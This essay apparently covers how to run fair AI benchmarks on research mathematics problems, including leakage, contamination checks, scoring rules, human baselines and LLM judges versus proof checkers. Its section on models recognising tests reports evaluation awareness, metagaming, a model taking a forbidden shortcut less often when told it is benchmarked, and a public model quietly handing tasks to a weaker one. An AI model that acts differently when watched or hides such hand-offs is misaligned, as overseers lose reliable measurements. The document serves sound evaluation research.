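The Ramanujan Challenge of July 2026 used both encryption and hashes. A group at the Technion in Haifa posted ten problems about formulas for constants such as π and e. A computer can check such a formula to any number of digits, but that doesn't prove it. According to *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (2026), the group knew proofs of eight of the formulas and kept the proofs encrypted at first, while the other two were conjectures that nobody had proved.

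The hashes let entrants prove later that they had a solution on a given day without showing it to rivals. Ramanujan Machine (2026), the group's website, listed the SHA-256 hash and arrival time of each submission, and the group asked people not to post complete solutions before August 1. When one participant uploaded two files a second time, the same two hashes appeared, so the site evidently did not add a fresh salt to each upload. This does little harm when the files are long proofs.

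*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that the prevalent models could not solve any of the problems from a single prompt when the group posted them, but that many submissions solved some. A failed one-shot trial therefore proves little about what people will manage with the same generation of tools. The submissions do not measure what a model can do alone, because the entrants worked by themselves with whatever help they chose.

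### Who sees the problems during the test

Commercial models run on servers that their developers control, directly or through a cloud company, so testing one means sending it the problems. First Proof could accept this in June because it did not plan to reuse the problems. GPT-5.5 Pro was not available on no-retention terms in April, but three systems sent it the problems in late May. This could not have raised their scores, because the model was already finished, and the organisers published everything on June 10.

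Problems that organisers want to reuse need more protection. Until recently, either the testers handed over their prompts or the developer handed over the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a third option that Google tried in August. The model runs on the prompts inside a sealed computing environment, where Google cannot see the prompts and the testers cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that define it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way, using unreleased prompts.

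This is better than a promise not to look, but testers still have to trust the environment, which is a Google Cloud product. Flash-Lite is also a small model from an older generation. It would be much harder to seal off a leading model that works for 24 hours and searches the web.

A public body can also keep the problems secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The developer can't choose the questions or prepare for them, but the prompts still have to reach the model.

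If a system can search the web during a run, it may find a posted solution, and its queries may reveal the problem's wording to the search company. Jiang and colleagues note that three of the five systems in First Proof's October round ran with web search on. Allowing search is reasonable for unpublished problems, because mathematicians search the literature too.

Reusing problems is riskier once their solutions are public. To test automatic graders, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused 16 of the June proofs, whose referee reports were already online. The researchers blocked GitHub and the First Proof website, then checked which sites the AI agents had visited. This check matters because a block list covers only the copies that somebody thought of.

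Organisers can also put a canary string in their files, a unique piece of random text that developers can search for to keep the files out of their training data. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. If it can't, that shows very little, since the model may have trained on the file without memorising the string, or somebody may have copied the problems and left the string out.

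Organisers who run a test more than once usually divide the problems into sets. A public set lets people learn the format. A semi-private set, such as the one for ARC-AGI-3, is unpublished, but organisers send its problems to commercial models through the developers' servers. Organisers keep a private set only on machines they control, so they can use it to test only systems that can run there.

It is safest not to reuse a problem once a hosted model has seen it, at least for testing models trained later. The company may have kept the text, and by then the graders know the answer too. First Proof therefore writes new problems for each batch and publishes the old ones with the solutions, referee reports and logs. SOOHAK is withholding its full set until the end of 2026 and meanwhile tests models on request, but each test of a hosted model is another chance for the problems to leak. An exposed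 problem is still good for an offline test of a model whose training ended before the problem got out.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Rules for contributors are of little use if the organisers give the problems to a developer. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. The contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems or put them in shared online editors. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

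A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but had verbally agreed not to train on them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave more detail on the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but it had been free to tell contributors that an AI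 company was paying.

The holdout set was not ready when o3's score came out. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on that set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Some commenters wanted the agreement on training in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, since nobody could check whether OpenAI kept to it. Others pointed out that a company with the questions and answers can tune a model to them without training on them, by testing every experimental version and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI said it had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, and the short time between the first problems and o3's announcement makes this plausible. But outsiders had no way to check, and a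 benchmark is kept private so that they don't have to take a developer's word for it.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. The current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Disclosing this access does not remove it, and even the holdout set is only partly protected, because a company that has the problem statements can pay mathematicians to solve them.

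Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% had contained errors. FutureHouse could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they were public. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding errors in the others. Organisers who keep their problems secret have to pay for the checking that the public would otherwise do.

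### How a leak shows afterwards

The clearest sign of a leak is a detail that nobody would arrive at independently. In Problem 2 of First Proof's June batch, for example, the copied labels showed which paper the systems had followed. A tester can plant such details by giving the variables in a secret solution odd names, and then check the systems' answers for those names.

Mistakes in the answer key can also help detect leaks, because a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key has probably seen it. Where Epoch AI's June corrections changed an answer, testers could look for the old one in the responses of models tested on the first version.

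Without such clues, the best check is to compare scores on exposed problems with scores on fresh ones of the same kind. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra. The company's older hacking test used known software flaws that might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version with flaws from the previous three months.

This comparison needs a lot of problems. Suppose a model scores 25% on 250 exposed problems and is then tested on 50 holdout problems. If there has been no leak, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50), or about 6.7 percentage points. A gap of up to about 13 points could easily be chance, so the model would have to score roughly 12% or less on the holdout set before anyone could be fairly confident that something was wrong. Even then, the holdout problems might just be harder.

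Researchers have also developed statistical tests for whether a model trained on a particular text. Most of them rely on the fact that a model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has seen, but it also does this for ordinary text it hasn't seen. Hayes and colleagues, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), tried to correct for this by training many comparison models with and without the texts in question. Under realistic conditions, their test still ranked a text from the training data above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

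A test of that strength might flag 30% of leaked problems while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. On a set of ten problems, it would flag three on average if every problem had leaked and one if none had, which is too small a difference to support an accusation.

It is easier to test whether a model trained on a whole file than on a single problem. The order of the questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so a tester can shuffle them 99 times and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the original and the shuffled versions. If the model did not train on the file, the original has a one in 100 chance of ranking first. But this test detects only a model that trained on the questions in their published order, and it works poorly on a short file.

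Newer results are no easier to interpret. The contamination check in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* flagged none of the problems with redefined operators, which suggests that it isn't prone to false alarms. But those problems look stranger than the originals, so a check that only responded to familiar style would have given the same result.

All the tests based on probabilities need the probability that a model assigns to text the tester supplies, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. For ten research problems and a commercial model, statistics will rarely settle whether there was a leak, so organisers should focus on keeping the problems secret beforehand and planting details that would expose a copy.

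## Running the AI systems and a human comparison group

The organisers have to choose settings for each system, and these can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, on the 340 "Challenge" problems of their mathematics test SOOHAK. With three attempts at each problem, the model solved 18.5% at medium reasoning effort and 26.5% at high effort. When it could also write five times as much text per problem, it solved 29.7%.

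### Public or internal models

A test of a public model measures AI that people can use today, and others can repeat the test. It may understate what AI can do, because developers have stronger unreleased models. A developer's headline score, however, may overstate what the public product can do. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic’s system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some of the headline results depend on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that the public cannot get, and that this is common across the industry.

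A public model may also have safeguards that lower its score. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public one, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that an earlier version, Fable 5, quietly passed the hardest tasks to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own table for the next version, Fable 5.1, shows that the safeguards lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to hacking.

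Someone who tests reasoning about unfamiliar biology could therefore grade the wrong model without knowing it. The log should record which model answered each call, and the report should count refusals and hand-overs to another model separately. These count as failures when deciding whether to buy the product, but a tester who wants to measure how well the model reasons should apply for the unrestricted version.

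### Who runs the test

Outside testers may lower a model's score by choosing bad settings, as ARC Prize did when its harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action. Developers know their models better but have a reason to keep re-running a test until the score looks good. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that a company can quickly re-run evaluations under different conditions to maximise its scores, and that doing so helps with marketing. They had no proof that OpenAI had done this for GPT-6 Astra, but they noted that the model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model, gave barely any details of one internal test, not even the number of items.

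Developers also make mistakes when running their own models. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had to revise the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

A sensible compromise is for the organisers to run everything, after letting each developer check the settings on practice problems. Nobody should change the settings after that.

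### Harness, tools and limits

A harness can inflate a model's score by supplying advice about the test's format, or lower it by discarding the model's notes. The effect can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's very different scores with ARC Prize's two harnesses show. A tester who wants to find out whether any AI system can do a certain kind of work, rather than compare models, should accept any harness people submit.

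Tools can replace the reasoning that a problem is meant to test. A model that can run code can answer the first question about plims by listing every possible order of meetings, without noticing the argument about odd and even numbers. But banning code would lower the score in a field where every researcher uses it. Web search presents the same tradeoff, since it can supply a method as well as an answer. For an invented domain, there is nothing useful to find online, so switching search off prevents a leak without putting the model at a disadvantage.

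Tight limits on time or money lower the scores of systems that improve with longer work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company measures capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find their upper limit, but measures safety at the lowest setting, which covers most actual use. Organisers can likewise choose the time or money limit that suits their claim, though reporting scores at two or three limits is even better. If the score is still rising at the highest one, as it was for GPT-OSS-120B, the result is only a lower bound.

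More reasoning effort does not help with every kind of question. SOOHAK also includes 99 flawed questions, which contradict themselves or lack a unique answer, and a model gets credit only for identifying the flaw. GPT-OSS-120B's score on these questions fell from 60.6% to 52.5% when it reasoned harder, and recovered only to 55.6% with the larger allowance. The initial drop is eight questions and could be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement seen on the other problems.

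### One attempt or the best of several

Suppose a system faces ten research problems. It always solves three and never solves another three. It has a one-in-three chance of solving each of the remaining four on any given attempt.

If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1/3 and three attempts, this is 19/27, or about 70%. If the system gets credit for its best attempt at each problem, it should therefore solve about 3 + 4 × 0.70 = 5.8 problems. The last column of the table assumes that graders wrongly accept 5% of bad proofs.

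| Scoring rule | Expected number solved | Expected false passes on the three impossible problems |
|---|---|---|
| All three attempts must succeed | 3.1 | about 0 |
| One attempt | 4.3 | 0.15 |
| Best of three | 5.8 | 0.43 |
| Best of ten | 6.9 | 1.2 |

Every row describes the same system. Taking the best of several attempts also magnifies grading errors, because each extra attempt is another chance for a convincing wrong proof to get past a tired referee. With ten attempts, the system would have a 40% chance of a false pass on each problem it cannot solve.

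Choosing the best complete run has a similar effect. A developer who runs the whole test five times and publishes the best total would report an average of 5.4 for this system, compared with 4.3 for a single run.

In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% of the SOOHAK Challenge problems per attempt and 44.1% when the best of three counted. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, the formula would give 66% for the best of three. But its correct answers all came from 150 problems, which it solved in about two out of three attempts on average. Choosing between per-attempt and best-of-three scoring can still determine whether one system beats another. On the flawed questions, GPT-5 and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash tied at 43.1% per attempt, but GPT-5 reached 61.6% on best of three and Gemini 3 Flash reached 50.5%.

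"Best of three" also requires someone who can tell which attempt is right, and a user with a new problem usually can't. The main score should come from one submission per problem. The system may write 50 drafts and choose among them, if it does this without help and the report includes the full cost. If the organisers can afford several runs, they should report the average and give the best-of-several figure separately. They may repeat a run after a server fault, but they should make that decision from the log, before anyone reads the answer.

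### Showing that nobody helped

Even minor human help, such as OpenAI's staff gave in First Proof's February round, can inflate a score. Organisers can rule it out by running the systems themselves, as First Proof's did from June onwards. Otherwise they depend on logs, which should let a stranger reconstruct the run:

- every prompt, with its time and the version of the model that answered;
- every tool call and every page the system fetched;
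- every restart, and the reason for it;
- the final output, unedited.

A log can leave things out, so it needs outside checks. The team can publish a hash of its code and prompts before it sees the problems, so that nobody can add a hint later without being detected. The organisers can also compare the log with the provider's bill. If the bill shows four million tokens and the log accounts for one million, somebody made attempts that the log doesn't include.

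Some organisers may want to test people and AI working together, which is closer to how many researchers work. That is a good test, but the comparison group should then be similar people working without AI.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 already did this often.

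The 2026 system cards report high rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. The model's written reasoning expressed awareness of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which gives a rate of 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Apollo's figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, because Apollo counted what the model wrote, while Anthropic examined the model's internal states and counted cases in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice.

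Models show less suspicion of being tested when the material is realistic. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% when a mixture of models did the original work.

Most of this research is about behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Reasoning is harder to fake, because a model that knows a question comes from an exam still has to work out the proof.

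A model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, can affect its score. The Astra system card suggests that testers can treat evaluations with a lot of metagaming much like contaminated ones. On a mathematics test, a model might infer that the problem has a known answer and a fairly short proof. A researcher who meets the same problem at work has no such assurance, so the inference inflates the model's score. Metagaming can also lower the score. In one hacking test, much of Astra's metagaming was about whether the task was intentionally impossible, and a model that decides it is may give up.

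Evidence is mixed on how much awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on their behaviour. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark cut the rate at which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It does suggest that findings about one model may not hold for its successor, so testers should measure the effect on the models they are testing. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for estimating neither the size nor the direction of the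 effect.

Reading transcripts can reveal awareness, but it probably misses a lot. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a ready-made rubric in which a score of 4 or more counts as awareness, and remarks about an "artificial scenario" qualify. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. At its best layer in each model, the probe could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations clearly better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores barely correlated with what the models wrote. These results don't prove that the models knew they were being tested without saying so, because the probe may partly have detected that benchmark questions have a different style from chats. But they do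 show that a transcript with no sign of awareness is only weak evidence that the model was unaware.

The simplest remedy in a reasoning test is to tell every system and every human participant that they are being tested. This reduces the effect of differences in how readily models infer that they are being tested. The organisers can also include a few problems with no solution and say so in the instructions, so that participants and systems have no reason to assume every problem has an answer.

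To measure what remains, they can give each problem twice in separate sessions, once as a numbered test question and once as a colleague's request during a longer piece of work, and compare the results as matched pairs. They can also check whether a conclusion still holds without the transcripts in which a model voiced suspicion. On OpenAI's coding tasks, for example, Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than its predecessor overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced suspicion.

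### SOOHAK's human teams

A score of five out of ten is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score on the same problems. For comparison, SOOHAK tested 25 people in five teams of five. Three teams were mathematics undergraduates, two of them with medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The fourth team was made up of computer science students with olympiad experience, and the fifth was made up of researchers with PhDs in mathematics or computer science. Each participant received $340. The teams had a nominal 4.5 hours for 79 problems and could use the internet and any software except AI.

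The best team, mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, attempted 38 problems and solved 30. The PhD researchers did worse than both of the olympiad-trained mathematics teams. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, not to a lack of ability, and the time available supports their explanation. If a team had divided all 79 problems among its members, each person would have had about 17 minutes per problem, but a single Challenge problem had often taken its author a day or more to create. Someone with contest training knows how to find a short solution and when to skip a question, while a researcher's deep knowledge of one field helps with only a few of the problems.

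Teams seemed more engaged when they worked in a shared room. The best team divided the work and cross-checked answers, while a team with two olympiad gold medallists worked in parallel and solved 25 of the 44 problems it attempted. People avoided long questions full of notation, even when these weren't especially hard. The organisers did not fully standardise the sessions, which may explain some of the differences between teams.

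The size of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the human teams depends on which human score is used. The model solved 60.8% of the 79 problems in a single attempt. The teams together solved 40 problems (50.6%), but this counts every problem that at least one team solved, so it is in effect a best-of-five score. The best single team solved 38%. The teams had 4.5 hours, which is very little time for research-level mathematics, so these results don't show that the model is better at research than the people were.

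### Who is a fair comparison

Who to recruit depends on what the test is meant to show. If a company wants to know whether a model could replace its specialists, it should compare the model with those specialists working with their normal tools. If the question is how well a system reasons about unfamiliar material, specialists may be the wrong comparison because the material is familiar to them.

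SOOHAK's contributors described this mismatch. Many of their hardest problems relied on what they called folklore, meaning steps that a professional could work out from standard facts and shared habits but that nobody has published as a theorem. One problem asks how simply a particular three-dimensional space can fit inside a certain family of four-dimensional ones. Its author thought solving it would require skill at manipulating Kirby diagrams, which topologists use to draw such spaces. A topologist who draws them every week would find the problem hard but the domain familiar, while a model may have seen very little text that explains how to manipulate them.

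Conversely, a model may have read the one paper that makes a problem easy, while a well-qualified person has not. For example, a human baseline for First Proof's Möbius band problem would mostly measure how many participants had read Schwartz's published proof.

A useful comparison group therefore includes both insiders, who work in the problem's exact field, and outsiders, who have similar training in a neighbouring one. If insiders succeed and outsiders fail, the problem depends on specialised knowledge, and a model may fail only because it lacks this knowledge. If outsiders do nearly as well as insiders, the problem tests reasoning that doesn't depend on the specialism. Everyone is an outsider to an invented domain, which is one of the main reasons to invent one.

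The AI systems and the human participants should also start with the same information. ARC Prize gave both the same opening instructions and list of possible actions. If a harness team has spent weeks on earlier problems in the same format, the human participants should at least get a few practice problems. Pay should reward correct work and not just attendance, because people who get nothing extra for another hour on a hard proof may stop early and make the model look better.

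*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, but its requirements for human baselines would suit any field. Reports should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores.

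### What the author's own estimate is worth

In many tests that use research problems, the only human comparison is the author's statement of how long the problem took. This is a weak baseline, though better than nothing, especially if the author writes it before seeing any AI result. It describes one person, who chose the problem, and it depends on memory. The time may include months spent finding the right question, which the AI system is given, or leave out years spent learning the methods. Authors also submit only problems they have solved, so this selection effect makes the human success rate 100%.

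A stronger baseline requires qualified people who have never seen the solution. For ten problems, the organisers might recruit three people per problem and give each of them up to 16 hours over a week. Participants would have the same problem statement, literature and software as the AI systems, but could not use AI. This could take 480 hours of expert time before any grading. Participants would submit written proofs, and the organisers would mix these anonymously with the AI systems' proofs so that the graders applied the same standard to both.

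Suppose 9 of these 30 human attempts succeed within the 16-hour limit, while an AI system solves five of the ten problems in one attempt each. The fair comparison is a 30% success rate for people with 50% for the system. Counting the problems that at least one person solved would be misleading unless the system also had three attempts at each. Averaging the times of the nine successful attempts would be just as misleading, because the other 21 would have needed longer. If only one of the three people assigned to a problem finishes, we know only that the median time for that problem is more than 16 hours.

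This design would show whether other experts find a problem as hard as its author did, and organisers could learn much of this from a smaller trial with two or three problems. But even the full design can't show what a specialist would do with six months, which is how long some research problems take.

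## Choosing between expert graders, language-model judges and proof checkers

A test with ten problems, one AI system and three people per problem produces 40 written proofs. Organisers can have them graded by experts, an LLM judge, or a proof checker such as Lean, a program that mechanically verifies proofs written in its own formal language. Experts are the slowest and most expensive of the three, so it matters how much of their work the other two can take over.

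### Shared blind spots

The main argument against LLM judges is that a judge trained on similar material may share the blind spots of the system it grades. If a model writes a false step because similar steps are nearly always valid in its training text, a judge trained on the same text is likely to accept it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) applies this argument to medicine, where a GPT-based judge may give high marks to GPT-written clinical text because neither model can recognise the errors in it.

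The problem should be worst in a novel domain. A language model judging a textbook proof has probably trained on many like it, so a departure from the usual argument stands out. In a new domain there is no usual argument, and a judge that can't follow the reasoning can only check whether it resembles good reasoning. Two failed proofs from First Proof's June round would have passed on resemblance alone, although one relied on an invented theorem and the other misapplied a real one.

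There is good evidence that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some wrong options are probably tempting to anyone, but that doesn't explain why models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so using a judge from another company helps less than one might hope.

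Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges by treating their answers as the answer key. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, and it overrated less accurate ones because it marked shared mistakes as correct. This is a problem when testing the strongest system available, since every other judge is weaker.

A panel of LLM judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges from different vendors made correlated errors, even with each vendor's more capable models. It lists several possible causes besides shared training, including unwritten conventions, which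 would mislead any judge.

All this evidence that models err together comes from short answers and labels, so it doesn't show how often a judge will miss a flaw in a long argument. A judge can also be useful without being fully independent. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, AI agents reviewed their own mathematical claims and rejected three of 831. A separate verifier then rejected 20 of 206 claims that the agents had accepted. The 206 were not a random sample, so the two rates aren't comparable, but the verifier evidently raised objections that self-review had missed.

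### What a judge offers

The case for LLM judges is that they are cheap, fast and consistent, and can grade every answer. Expert grading can be very slow. In OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared unlabelled work by models and professionals, and each comparison took over an hour. The published results used three attempts at each of 220 tasks and three graders per attempt, or 1,980 comparisons per model.

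OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks because a tie counts as half agreement with a win or a loss, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader got about three quarters of the way from 50% to the experts' level. It agreed with the experts less on work by capable OpenAI models, as would be expected if it favoured related models. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, for instance those that required internet access.

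Language-model judges do best when they only have to compare a final answer with a reference answer. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had a judge do this for 800 answers to olympiad problems, and it agreed with human graders on 791. An organiser who only needs to check final answers against a reference has little reason to pay experts.

A language-model judge can apply the same instructions to every answer, but this consistency is less valuable than it seems. The judge will also repeat its mistakes, and grading more answers won't average them out.

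### Tests on olympiad proofs

Full proofs are much harder to grade. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The researchers tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added five others after the initial grading. Each model attempted every problem four times. Two experts graded each solution independently. All the graders were former national team members or finalists in team selection. The researchers then had three models grade the solutions, giving them the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. The table shows average scores out of 42 for five of the 11 models.

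| Grader | Score for DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Score for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Score for QwQ | Score for o1-pro | Score for o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 12.6 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 12.0 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 17.1 |

When o3-mini graded its own solutions, it gave them about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also ranked QwQ first among the 11 models, although the experts had given QwQ almost no points. The best judge, o4-mini, came closer to the experts' scores but gave 41.3% more points to solutions from models made by OpenAI, its own developer.

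These judges are old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. But the failures show why a judge's error rate matters most on a hard test, where nearly every solution is wrong and nearly every mistake a judge can make is therefore to pass a bad one.

Luong and colleagues report two results that seem to conflict. Their IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, each graded by a human expert. A judge sees only the problem and the solution, and must sort the solution into one of four categories of roughly equal size. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Yet when the same team's automatic proof grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 14 models, its scores correlated strongly with the experts' scores (0.96 on a basic set of problems and 0.93 on an advanced one).

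Two differences explain most of the gap. The automatic grader had a reference solution and grading guidelines, and the researchers compared its average scores over 30 problems, so overmarking one proof could cancel out undermarking another. Adding the same amount to every score also leaves a correlation unchanged, so a judge that gave every proof two extra points would still correlate perfectly. A judge may therefore rank systems well even if its verdicts on individual proofs are unreliable. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

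The automatic grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unconventional. The second fault is especially damaging in a test of new reasoning, where unconventional correct solutions are the most interesting results.

A more recent test shows how much language-model judges depend on reference material. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues made 48 flawed solutions by planting errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

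How a model is asked to grade also matters. When the researchers took the most common of 16 grades from Gemini 3 Pro, its kappa was 0.46 and its grades were too high by an average of more than one point out of seven. They then had it argue for every possible grade from 0 to 7 and rate those arguments repeatedly, which raised its kappa to 0.63. But this method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme.

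Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than models' own errors, and Gemini 3 Pro is a generation behind the leading models of late 2026. A model that can solve most of First Proof's October problems may well be a better judge. But the USAMO problems had been public for over a year, so they were unusually familiar to these judges. Organisers should test the judge they plan to use on their own kind of problem.

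### The judge and First Proof's referees

The organisers of First Proof's June round published the referees' reports, which made such a measurement possible on research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, by a Stanford team that included Mohammed Abouzaid, turned the reports into a grading benchmark. The team left out one of the four AI systems because its proofs contained too many errors, and kept only proofs on which the referees clearly agreed. That left three correct proofs and 13 flawed ones, which contained 24 distinct errors.

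The judge was GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort. It had to find each error and explain what was wrong, because naming the right line for the wrong reason doesn't show that it understood the flaw. In a single reading, it found 54% of the errors that the referees had found (its *recall*), and 76% of its objections matched one of theirs (its *precision*).

The team also tried a more structured method, in which a model first rewrites the proof as small modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. It then checks one module at a time, and a final step selects the serious objections. This raised recall to 66%, with precision at 77%.

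Breaking up a proof puts a claim next to the step that uses it, which makes it much easier to notice a mismatch that could be overlooked in a long proof. In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second.

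The difference between 54% and 66% is only about three errors out of 24, so on its own it is weak evidence for the structured method. The method also did better on two larger collections, which makes the improvement more believable. Three correct proofs are too few to show how often either method would wrongly reject one. A judge needs to find only one fatal error to reject a proof, so a judge that misses 46% of the errors doesn't necessarily pass 46% of the flawed proofs.

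Two details support the argument about blind spots. First, the team ran the ordinary judge repeatedly and pooled its objections, but found almost no further errors. Repeated runs should have caught some if the judge had missed them at random. Second, at least two of the three systems whose proofs it graded ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, a model closely related to the judge. The study did not try a judge from another company on these proofs, so it can't show whether this similarity caused the missed errors.

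The same team tested a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on more familiar and less familiar material. On AI solutions to olympiad and other competition problems, it found around 90% of the errors in eight readings, with or without the structured method. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, it missed about 40% of the 109 known errors with either method, even after eight readings. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may have been real mistakes that the authors hadn't reported. The drop is in the direction expected from the argument, but it can't be attributed to novelty alone, because research papers are also longer than competition solutions.

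### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean avoids the blind-spot problem. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and definitions by fixed rules, no matter who wrote the proof, how long it is or how convincing it sounds. It therefore rejects a proof with a skipped step that a tired referee would miss.

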